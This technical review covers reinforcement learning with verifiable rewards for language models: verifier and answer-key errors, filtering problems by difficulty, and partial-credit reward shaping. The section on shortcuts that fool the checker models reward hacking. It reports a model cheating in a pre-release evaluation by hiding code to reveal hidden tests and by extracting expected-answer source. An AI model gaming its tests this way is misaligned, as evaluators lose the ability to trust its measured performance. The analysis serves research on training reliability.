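Tasks differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in METR's data as a whole, repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, with independent runs, the figure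 would be about 60 percent. An average success rate near 50 percent can therefore come largely from tasks with success rates near 0 or near 100 percent, and a retry often repeats the first result.

Failures also recur in newer agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. In one category, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at any task fully correct.

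In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that can sometimes solve a task solve it every time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also covers matters such as sensitivity to rewording, improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Consistency between runs remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

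### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let a be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. The share of rewards that go to correct answers is then

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With a at 0.5 percent and b at 1 percent, this gives:

| Success rate p | Rewards that go to wrong answers | Recorded failures that are correct answers |
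|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.0005% | 91% |

The verifier's errors do almost no harm at intermediate success rates, but they matter much more near 0 and 100 percent. When the model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, only about one in six rewards goes to a correct answer, and when it succeeds 99 percent of the time, about half of the answers marked wrong are correct.

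Errors that strike at random do less damage than the table suggests. The recorded success rate is

q = a + (1 − a − b)p

so its gradient is (1 − a − b) times the gradient of p. Here the factor is 0.985. Training on the recorded rewards therefore pushes in the right direction on average, with 98.5 percent of the strength. The problem is the noise around that average. At 0.1 percent, five out of six rewarded rollouts are wrong, and their effects cancel out only over many groups. GRPO also gives the problem about 2.4 times less weight than it should, because the recorded success rate is 0.6 percent instead of 0.1.

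A second verifier helps at either end. At p = 0.1 percent, the trainer only has to recheck the 0.6 percent of rollouts that passed. If the second verifier had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, wrong answers would make up about 2.5 percent of rewarded rollouts instead of 83 percent. At p = 99 percent, the trainer would recheck the 2 percent of rollouts that failed.

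Wrong answer keys cause more lasting trouble, because the error repeats every time the problem comes up. A policy that answers such a problem correctly on every rollout always gets a reward of 0, so the problem looks impossibly hard. Suppose 1 percent of a training set has wrong keys and the policy can't solve 5 percent of the rest. About one in six of the problems that never earn a reward then has a wrong key. If the policy improves until it fails on only 0.5 percent of the rest, the share rises to two in three, so most of the problems that look hardest may have wrong keys. Any reward the policy gets on a problem with a wrong key is for a wrong answer.

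Benchmark answer keys can be very unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. All the models had markedly higher measured accuracy on the remaining 26. The error rate is probably lower than 48 percent in training sets of competition mathematics, where a final answer is easier to check than the outcome of a conversation about a flight booking. But even a 1 percent error rate would make it impossible to tell from the score whether a model at 99 percent had anything left to learn.

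### Shortcuts that fool the checker

The policy can also learn to produce false positives. If one trick passes the verifier every time, training reinforces it exactly as it would a real solution. Which one the policy ends up using can depend on which is more common at the start.

A toy model with three strategies illustrates this. An honest solution has a probability of 0.1 percent, a shortcut that always fools the verifier has 0.5 percent, and the remaining 99.4 percent of rollouts fail. Each strategy has a score zᵢ, and its probability πᵢ is proportional to e to the power zᵢ. Following the plain policy gradient, the scores change at the rate

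dzᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − q)

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and q is the average reward. Both the solution and the shortcut earn a reward of 1, but the shortcut is five times as common, so its score rises five times as fast and its lead keeps growing. By the time the verifier accepts 99 percent of rollouts, the shortcut accounts for 98.8 percent and the honest solution for only 0.2.

If the starting probabilities were swapped, the honest solution would finish at 98.8 percent, and the reward curve would be identical. Giving the problem more weight, as GRPO and maximum likelihood do when successes are rare, would speed up learning but wouldn't change the final split between the two strategies, because the weight multiplies both updates by the same factor.

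This calculation leaves out the fact that real policies share parameters between strategies, which could help or hurt the honest strategy. Still, it suggests that shortcuts are most dangerous on problems where honest solutions are rarest.

Capable models find such shortcuts. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. The evaluation can't show how the model came to cheat, but a training run that used the same tests as its verifier would have rewarded every cheating attempt that went undetected.

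### How many trials it takes

If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which such a run of failures has a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

Zero successes in 128 rollouts shows only that the success rate p is below about 2.3 percent. One problem set chosen for that result later had a measured success rate of 0.57 percent.

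The same formula applies to failures. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Training runs sample each problem far fewer times than this. Even 16 successes in a GRPO group of 16 are compatible with a success rate of 83 percent, so some problems that appear saturated are well short of it.

The arithmetic is symmetrical, but people usually ask different questions at the two extremes. One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem at all, provided that the verifier is right. Showing that a model is dependable takes more than one trial, because failures have to be shown to be very rare.

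A claim about a whole class of tasks requires testing many different tasks, because repeated runs on the same task tend to agree. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with faulty labels on far fewer than 1 percent of them. If broken tasks capped every model's score at 98 percent, every model's estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero. Extrapolating from easier thresholds doesn't solve the problem either. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, but one gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the other.

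Common benchmarks are too small to measure a one-point change reliably. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 percent.

Larger test suites also become less precise when models solve nearly all the tasks. In March 2026, METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the benchmark, leaving few tasks hard enough to distinguish it from a stronger one.

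## What is gained and lost by dropping problems that are always failed or always solved?

The standard response to both extremes is to filter out problems that the policy always fails or always solves and train on the rest. This can remove a lot of waste. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the untrained Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 competition-style math problems eight times. It failed every attempt on 34.3 percent of them and passed every attempt on 17.1 percent. Using larger groups reduces the waste slowly. In training runs on these problems, the share of groups with zero variance fell from 62 percent with 4 rollouts per problem to 48 percent with 8, 37 percent with 16 and 31 percent with 32.

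### Dynamic sampling

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known filter, dynamic sampling, in *DAPO*, their account of training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of problems and generate 16 rollouts for each.
2. Discard every group in which all the rollouts passed or all of them failed.
3. Add the other groups to a buffer. If it holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more problems and repeat.
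4. When the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

Discarding zero-variance groups removes no gradient from the update, since DAPO has no KL penalty. The update changes because dynamic sampling replaces those groups with mixed ones. If a share m of groups is mixed, a plain GRPO batch of N problems contains about mN useful groups, and dynamic sampling raises that to N. Apart from small effects of answer length, the average update keeps its direction, grows by a factor of 1/m and becomes less noisy. Plain GRPO with a batch of N/m problems would get much the same update from the same number of rollouts. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps the number of useful groups per batch steady, but it still has to generate the useless ones.

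In the DAPO experiments, Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per question. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent. Four changes to clipping, answer length and loss averaging raised this to 42 percent, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50. This was the largest single gain, but the experiment tested dynamic sampling only on top of the other four changes. In a separate comparison, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps, so part of the eight-point gain may reflect faster learning rather than a higher attainable accuracy.

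They give no figure for the extra rollouts but report that total training time barely changed, because each step has to wait for its longest rollouts anyway and the run needed fewer steps. Others found clear overhead. In Koyluoglu's runs with groups of eight, dynamic sampling dropped about half the groups and generated 34,280 rollouts to train on 16,000. Kong, Guo and colleagues found dynamic sampling 2.33 times slower than their own selection method (*Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*). *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that reported "steps" usually count only updates, when there can be several times as many rounds of sampling.

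The trainer generates on average 1/m groups for each one it keeps, where m is the fraction of groups that are mixed, so the number rises steeply when mixed groups are rare. If 90 percent of groups have zero variance, it generates ten for each one it keeps. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on logic puzzles. The researchers allowed two rounds of sampling per step, and early in training both rounds often produced no mixed groups. They then trained on an unfiltered batch, and if they had some mixed groups but too few, they duplicated them. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 1.5 to 42.6 percent on the puzzles.

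*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers used more compute without improving accuracy. Its explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare, but DAPO's rule removes only whole groups in which every reward is the same.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) correctly objects that, with a fixed group size, the filter discards most hard problems and so concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. But plain GRPO learns nothing from the discarded groups either. The alternative is to keep sampling a hard problem until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 50 percent, 100 at 1 percent and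 1,000 at 0.1 percent.

### How narrow should the band be?

A stricter filter also drops problems with success rates close to 0 or 100 percent. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared filters that keep wider and narrower ranges of success rates in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with 16 rollouts per problem, refilled each batch as DAPO does, and averaged accuracy over five math benchmarks.

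| Success rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Above 0%, below 100% | 27.3% |
| 10–90% | 28.4% |
| 20–80% | 29.8% |
| 30–70% | 30.1% |
| 40–60% | 29.9% |

The five scores reported as averaging 27.3 percent actually average 28.1, but the trend holds after the correction. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30–70 percent band also beat plain GRPO, scoring 41.8 percent to its 39.6. The narrowest band passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but filling its batches took so many rollouts that the run could take longer overall.

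In the same experiment, dropping only the all-fail groups gave 24.9 percent and dropping only the all-pass groups gave 24.2 percent, both worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues conclude that a filter has to be balanced. But I think these losses are mostly noise, because removing groups that contribute almost nothing should not hurt performance.

 The AIME scores, which make up a fifth of the average, ranged from 0 to 13.3 percent across these runs.

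Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer the middle. With a KL penalty of weight β, there is a best policy that balances reward against distance from the starting policy. They state that the KL divergence between the two is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at 50 percent. At 50 percent, though, that inequality is false, as their own exact expression shows:

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

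With β at 0.04, this gives 20.1 at a success rate of 1 percent, 11.8 at 50 percent and 0.24 at 99 percent. The best policy is therefore furthest away on the problems that the model rarely solves. The model learns faster from problems in the middle, but it has more left to learn from the hard ones, so dropping a hard problem gives up far more than dropping a nearly solved one.

### Selecting by estimated difficulty

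A trainer can also rank problems instead of applying a cut-off. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) scores each problem by its "learnability", defined as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that problem. At every step, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem in a pool four times the size of the batch, and the trainer keeps the quarter with the highest scores. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and training matched the baseline's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

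Fewer steps did not always mean fewer rollouts. The GRPO run needed two-thirds as many steps but about four times as many rollouts per step, so it used roughly 2.7 times as many in total. The increase in time was smaller because updating the model took longer than sampling from it. A PPO step went from 220 to 280 seconds. For algorithms that already generate hundreds of rollouts per problem, the scoring adds only about 4 percent.

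*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that favouring problems with success rates near 50 percent also changes the objective. A trainer that samples in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, picks a problem at 50 percent about 25 times as often as one at 1 percent. Under Dr. GRPO the average update already contains the factor p(1 − p), so the problem at 50 percent gets about 640 times as much total weight. Dynamic sampling does not change the objective in this way, because it leaves the direction of the average update the same.

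A success rate near 50 percent doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model to guess the result of a coin flip. They also tried their method on Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning. Plenty of problems still had high scores for this model, but training on them barely improved it.

Kong and colleagues estimate difficulty from a problem's whole history, because the pass rate in a single group is noisy. In one of their runs, the model solved two problems on all eight attempts in their latest groups. Over 32 further attempts at each, it solved one every time and the other only 69 percent of the time. Their method, competence-difficulty alignment sampling (CDAS), gives each problem a difficulty D and the model a competence C, and predicts a pass rate of σ(C − D), where σ is the sigmoid function.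 D is the running average of the predicted pass rate minus the actual one, so it rises when the model does worse than expected. C is the negative of the average D over all problems. CDAS draws half of each batch from the problems just above the model's competence and half from those just below.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with each sampling method for 110 steps on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 45.9 percent with CDAS, 45.5 with dynamic sampling and 44.1 with random sampling. On a programming benchmark, CDAS and dynamic sampling tied at about 18 percent, 3 points ahead of random sampling. CDAS's advantage over dynamic sampling is therefore mainly speed.

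A history of this kind is useful only if problems come up repeatedly. In Koyluoglu's runs, the average problem came up at most 0.21 times, so there was no history to use. The Thompson-sampled curriculum instead pools problems into nine bins, according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It keeps an estimate, with an uncertainty, of how much the rewards in each bin currently vary. For each place in the batch, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. It picks bins with mixed results most often, but the estimate for an unused bin grows more uncertain, so that bin is eventually picked again.

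Koyluoglu compared several methods on Qwen3-1.7B, with eight problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and a learning rate tuned for each method. The untrained model scored 37.5 percent.

| Method | Accuracy after 250 steps | Rollouts generated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 16,000 |
| One-off filter before training | 41.2% | 16,000 |
| Fixed weights favouring harder solvable problems | 41.6% | 16,000 |
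| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3% | 16,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 34,280 |

The curriculum matches dynamic sampling with less than half the rollouts, but the table excludes the 303,760 rollouts used to sort the problems into bins. That is 19 times as many as the training run itself used, so the sorting is worthwhile only if many runs reuse the bins. The curriculum's lead over uniform sampling also depends on the set-up. With four problems per step and 16 rollouts each, uniform sampling reached 41.6 percent for the same 16,000 rollouts. With four problems and four rollouts each, the curriculum scored 1.4 points lower than uniform sampling.

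Across ten such configurations, the share of zero-variance groups that the curriculum removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when each batch covered a wider range of difficulty, but deliberately widening the range helped much less than this pattern would suggest. Removing zero-variance groups is evidently not enough if the remaining problems are too similar in difficulty.

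Other methods also try to predict which problems will be useful before generating any responses. GRESO, as Koyluoglu describes it, is more likely to skip a problem the more times in a row that problem's rewards have had zero variance. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an estimator that learns during training and keeps problems with intermediate predicted success. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) models each problem's progress from unsolved to solved as a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from noisy results. *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates difficulty without rollouts for the start of training, when there are no results yet.

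### Estimates go stale

Every policy update makes old estimates of success rates slightly less accurate. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) accounts for this in its predictor, whose uncertainty about each problem grows with the size of the policy updates since the last measurement. In Koyluoglu's longer runs, problems stayed in their original bins even after the model had learned to solve them, and the share of zero-variance groups rose from 10.7 to 14.2 percent over 1,000 steps.

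Staleness matters most when the trainer permanently deletes problems. Koyluoglu cites a search-agent training run in which about 20 percent of the queries went from zero variance to mixed results. A one-off filter would have removed those queries before they became useful. Dynamic sampling avoids this by retesting each problem whenever it comes up.

Difficulty labels from another model are a poor substitute for measuring difficulty on the model being trained. The stronger model's labels supplied with Koyluoglu's dataset identified only about a third of the problems that gave Qwen3-1.7B zero-variance groups. Bae and colleagues got 29.8 percent when they filtered during training for problems with success rates of 20–80 percent. When they applied the same band in advance, they got 28.4 percent using a larger model's success rates and 26.3 percent using those of their own starting model.

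### Filtering in large runs

Developers of large models describe their filters only briefly. According to Foster and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 4 on increasingly difficult problems and filtered out those with zero advantage, but published no experiments to support the choice. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − p, which favours the hardest. When Kong and colleagues tried that rule, it beat random sampling by only 0.6 points, and they note that it tends to select many problems with no successes. POLARIS, an open training recipe that Koyluoglu summarizes, removes only easy problems. Before training, it drops those the model solves in all eight attempts, and after each stage it drops those the model solves more than 90 percent of the time. The DAPO ablation is therefore the most detailed evidence here from a model as large as 32 billion parameters.

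### The problems left behind

Filtering can't add a training signal for the problems it discards. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, about 17,000 problems that the DAPO team assembled for its own run. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model solved fewer than half the problems even once. Some of the rest probably have wrong answer keys, and others have success rates of a few percent and would occasionally produce a mixed group. But if a trainer keeps only mixed groups, almost all its updates will come from the problems that the model solved at least once.

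Koyluoglu found little sign that a model improves on discarded problems through what it learns elsewhere. After training, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 36 of 500 test problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts, with or without the curriculum. Two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on about 32 such problems, so most of the change was luck. The curriculum instead made the model more reliable. The model solved 15.1 percent of problems in all 16 attempts with the curriculum, compared with 14.2 percent with uniform sampling, while the share solved at least once stayed about the same.

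At the easy end, a model can run short of informative training problems long before it has mastered the task. On GSM8K, Foster and colleagues had to double their candidate pool to eight times the batch size as accuracy on the training problems approached 95 percent, even though test accuracy was still below 60 percent.

### Checking a dataset before the run

Verma recommends sampling a few groups before a run. A somewhat larger sample can also show how much of a dataset a given model can learn from. The trainer draws, say, 100 problems at random and generates one group for each, with the same prompt, group size and token limit as the planned run. With groups of eight, this takes 800 rollouts. If 50 groups are mixed, the true share of mixed groups is probably between 40 and 60 percent, and dynamic sampling would generate about two groups for each one it keeps. If none are mixed, the true share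 is probably below 3 percent, and dynamic sampling would generate more than 30 groups for each one it keeps.

All-fail and all-pass groups need separate counts here too. If every group fails, something other than the problems may be at fault. Verma's first checks for a reward stuck at zero include the code that extracts the final answer and the format reward.

The check describes only the starting policy. The logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues used would have looked nearly useless at first, yet the model learned to solve them. A good result can also mislead, because a model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will produce mixed groups of right and wrong answers on almost all of them.

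## Can partial credit supply the missing signal?

Dropping the problems that a model always fails saves compute, but the model still can't solve them. An alternative is to keep these problems and use reward shaping, which gives more reward to failed attempts that get further. The trainer either adds rewards for partial progress to the pass-or-fail reward or replaces it with a graded one. Sixteen failed rollouts can then have different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal. But a higher-scoring failure isn't always closer to a correct solution.

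### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping is older than language models, and it has gone wrong before. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but had not penalized it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes this case and simplifies it to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the move into the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward along the row, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point. An agent that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones then scores highest by going back and forth forever.

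Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the example, γ is 1. The four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal can have a potential of 9.

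| Move | Original reward | With a flat bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Moving forward still earns 3 extra points, but moving back now costs 3, so going back and forth gains nothing. Over a whole attempt from s₀ to s_T, the potentials in between cancel and the additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

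If the final state has a potential of zero, this total depends only on where the attempt started. (Without discounting, any fixed final potential works.) Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

This guarantee does little for GRPO. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt. If finished rollouts all have the same potential, shaping adds the same total to each rollout's reward. Subtracting the group mean removes that total, so an all-fail group still has zero advantages.

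Older algorithms can benefit from potential-based shaping because, unlike GRPO, they keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping rewards for such a learner has the same effect as starting its estimates at values based on the potential.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. The differences in score between steps add up to the score of the finished response. This total varies between responses, so it can rank failures. But because it varies, the 1999 proof doesn't cover it, although the paper presents the optimal policy as unchanged. GRPO can learn from an all-fail group through a bonus on whole rollouts only if the bonus changes what the training rewards.

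### What to reward in a failed attempt

In programming, the simplest graded reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. Suppose a problem has ten tests and the policy passes each one independently half the time. It passes all ten in 0.1 percent of rollouts, so a pass-or-fail reward is almost always zero. The number of tests passed still varies between rollouts, and the policy can learn from that variation. Once it passes each test 90 percent of the time, it passes all ten in 35 percent of rollouts, and pass-or-fail training works well. This example favours partial credit because it assumes that whatever helps the policy pass one test also helps it pass all ten.

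Mathematical solutions don't come with tests for each step, so VinePPO, a variant of PPO, scores steps by sampling. The policy completes the same prefix (the opening part of a rollout) several times. The share of correct completions estimates the chance of success from that point, and each step's credit is the change in this estimate. Suppose the estimate is 25 percent at the start of a four-step attempt, 50 percent after the first and second steps, and zero after the third. The steps get credits of +0.25, 0, −0.50 and 0. These add up to −0.25, which is the rollout's reward of 0 minus the initial estimate. Dr. GRPO would give the whole rollout about the same total credit, but VinePPO divides it among the steps, and only the third step gets negative credit.

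If no continuation succeeds, every estimate is zero and so is every credit. A prefix written by the policy plus a continuation sampled from the policy is an ordinary rollout, so continuations, averaged over prefixes, succeed at exactly the problem's success rate. With eight rollouts, five prefixes from each and four continuations per prefix, a trainer samples 160 continuations. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that any of them is correct is at most 16 percent.

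*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead has a different policy, called the prover, complete the prefixes. A step receives credit for raising the prover's chance of success, and the trainer adds this credit to the outcome reward. The prover must suit the policy being trained and be of intermediate ability, because a very strong prover succeeds after any step and a very weak one fails after every step. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested VinePPO and progress rewards on a graph-search task. Both methods failed for lack of successful continuations. Stronger provers produced non-zero credits, but the policy still did not learn.

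Exam problems often come in parts, and a trainer could give credit for each correct part. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) uses problems with three linked parts, but puts solutions to the first two in the prompt as hints. The policy earns a reward only if its answer to the last part is correct, and the size of the reward depends on how another model rates the reasoning. This rule can distinguish between correct answers, but a group in which every attempt fails still earns no reward.

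The remaining option, which Lin and Ie use, is to reward the probability that the policy assigns to a known correct answer. After each sampled line of reasoning z, the trainer computes

R = π(y* | x, z)

where x is the problem and y* is the reference answer. Averaged over lines of reasoning, this equals the probability that the policy writes y*. The objective is therefore the same as with a pass-or-fail reward for that exact answer, but the trainer doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce it. If four lines of reasoning give the answer probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in a million, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

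Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant can outweigh differences of a few millionths. Lin and Ie's method avoids this problem by giving small probabilities more weight.

This reward can also be misleading. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, correctly ruling out the odd numbers might double the reward, but so might an unfounded preference for round numbers if the answer happens to be round. The reward also penalizes a correct answer written in a different form if the trainer computes the probability of only one version.

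### Puzzles the model had never solved

The clearest success for partial credit comes from DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems that Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Its main test uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. A program can remove the colour at the front of the tape and choose its next step based on that colour, or add a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text format for these programs so that models could not have seen solutions during pretraining.

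In the HAS puzzle family, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0 percent. In one failed attempt, its program rejected any tape that began with red, although the sequence could come later. The program also left out the declarations the format requires.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles and held back another 100 for testing. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 rollouts in total, and there was no KL penalty. They compared three ways of rewarding the programs:

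| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early gains, then a plateau after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | About 450 flat steps after the switch, then a jump to nearly 100% |

The graded reward alone was not enough for the model to solve the puzzles, but it brought the model close enough to learn from the pass-or-fail reward. Even a full-pass rate of 0.01 percent would give one complete solution about every 13 steps. Each solution would count heavily in its group, and because every puzzle in the family needs a similar method, a solution to one could help with the others. The warm-up probably also taught the model the unfamiliar format.

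During the flat stretch, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. The stretch lasted well over a day, based on Sun and colleagues' figure of about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 H100 processors. Afterwards the model solved all the test puzzles. In the example they print, when a colour doesn't match, the trained model's program goes back to the last point from which the sequence could still be completed, instead of stopping as before. This is the standard way to search for a pattern in a string.

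Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for networks that memorize their training examples and only much later learn to generalize. The comparison is loose because this model couldn't solve even the training puzzles before the jump. The one-parameter policy would also lead us to expect a slow start followed by rapid improvement.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on both REGEX, a puzzle family in which the whole tape must match a pattern, and a set of programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the simulation problems, so it trained on the pass-or-fail reward from the start, without a warm-up, and its success rate still jumped to about 70 percent near step 200. On REGEX, where the starting success rate was low but not zero, 100 steps of warm-up still made learning faster and steadier.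 When training on REGEX continued long after the jump, performance collapsed.

The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the program must put given colours at the beginning of the tape. Programs can add colours only at the end, so they have to move the rest of the tape to the back, one colour at a time. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, but no program passed them all. Evidently, a graded reward can stop producing improvement before the policy reaches its first full solution.

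### Attempts to shorten the wait

Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen earlier with experience replay. They saved successful rollouts and, when the same puzzle came up again, added as many as three of the most recent ones to the group. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge than with plain GRPO. They suspect convergence slowed because the saved rollouts came from older versions of the policy.

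They also combined replay with feedback from the verifier. When the model finished a program, the system replaced the end-of-text marker with information such as the failed tests and let the model continue. This also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. The model often repeated the same wrong program even after seeing which tests it had failed.

Training on related puzzles worked as an alternative to partial credit, but the choice of puzzles mattered. Sun and colleagues trained the model first on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. COMPR treats the tape as a binary number and asks whether it is at least a given value. It was about as difficult as REGEX, but the model trained on REGEX went on to master HAS, while the one trained on COMPR stayed at a low success rate. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to REGEX and HAS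 both involving finding patterns. This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of just two families.

### Ordinary programming problems

Partial credit did much less on problems from programming contests and job-interview practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They used GRPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, "binary" is the pass-or-fail reward and "graded" is the share of tests passed.

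| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, graded | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The graded reward did not reliably improve pass@1, and it lowered pass@16 by about 2 points. That drop is only about eight test problems, but it appeared in all four comparisons. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the graded reward led early in training and then lost its lead.

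Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up like Sun and colleagues', training for 256 steps on the graded reward and then 512 on the binary one. The DeepSeek model reached 40.6 percent at pass@1 and 57.8 at pass@16, almost the same as with the binary reward throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. HAS started with no full solutions, so the binary reward had nothing to reinforce. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the model had solved about 2,700 of the 3,521 training problems at least once by the end of training under either reward, so most problems could probably provide a binary signal at some point. The two sets of solved problems were nearly the same, with 52 solved only under one reward and 45 only under the other. This is evidence that partial credit doesn't routinely make hard problems solvable in a mixed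 dataset, where solving one problem may help little with the next.

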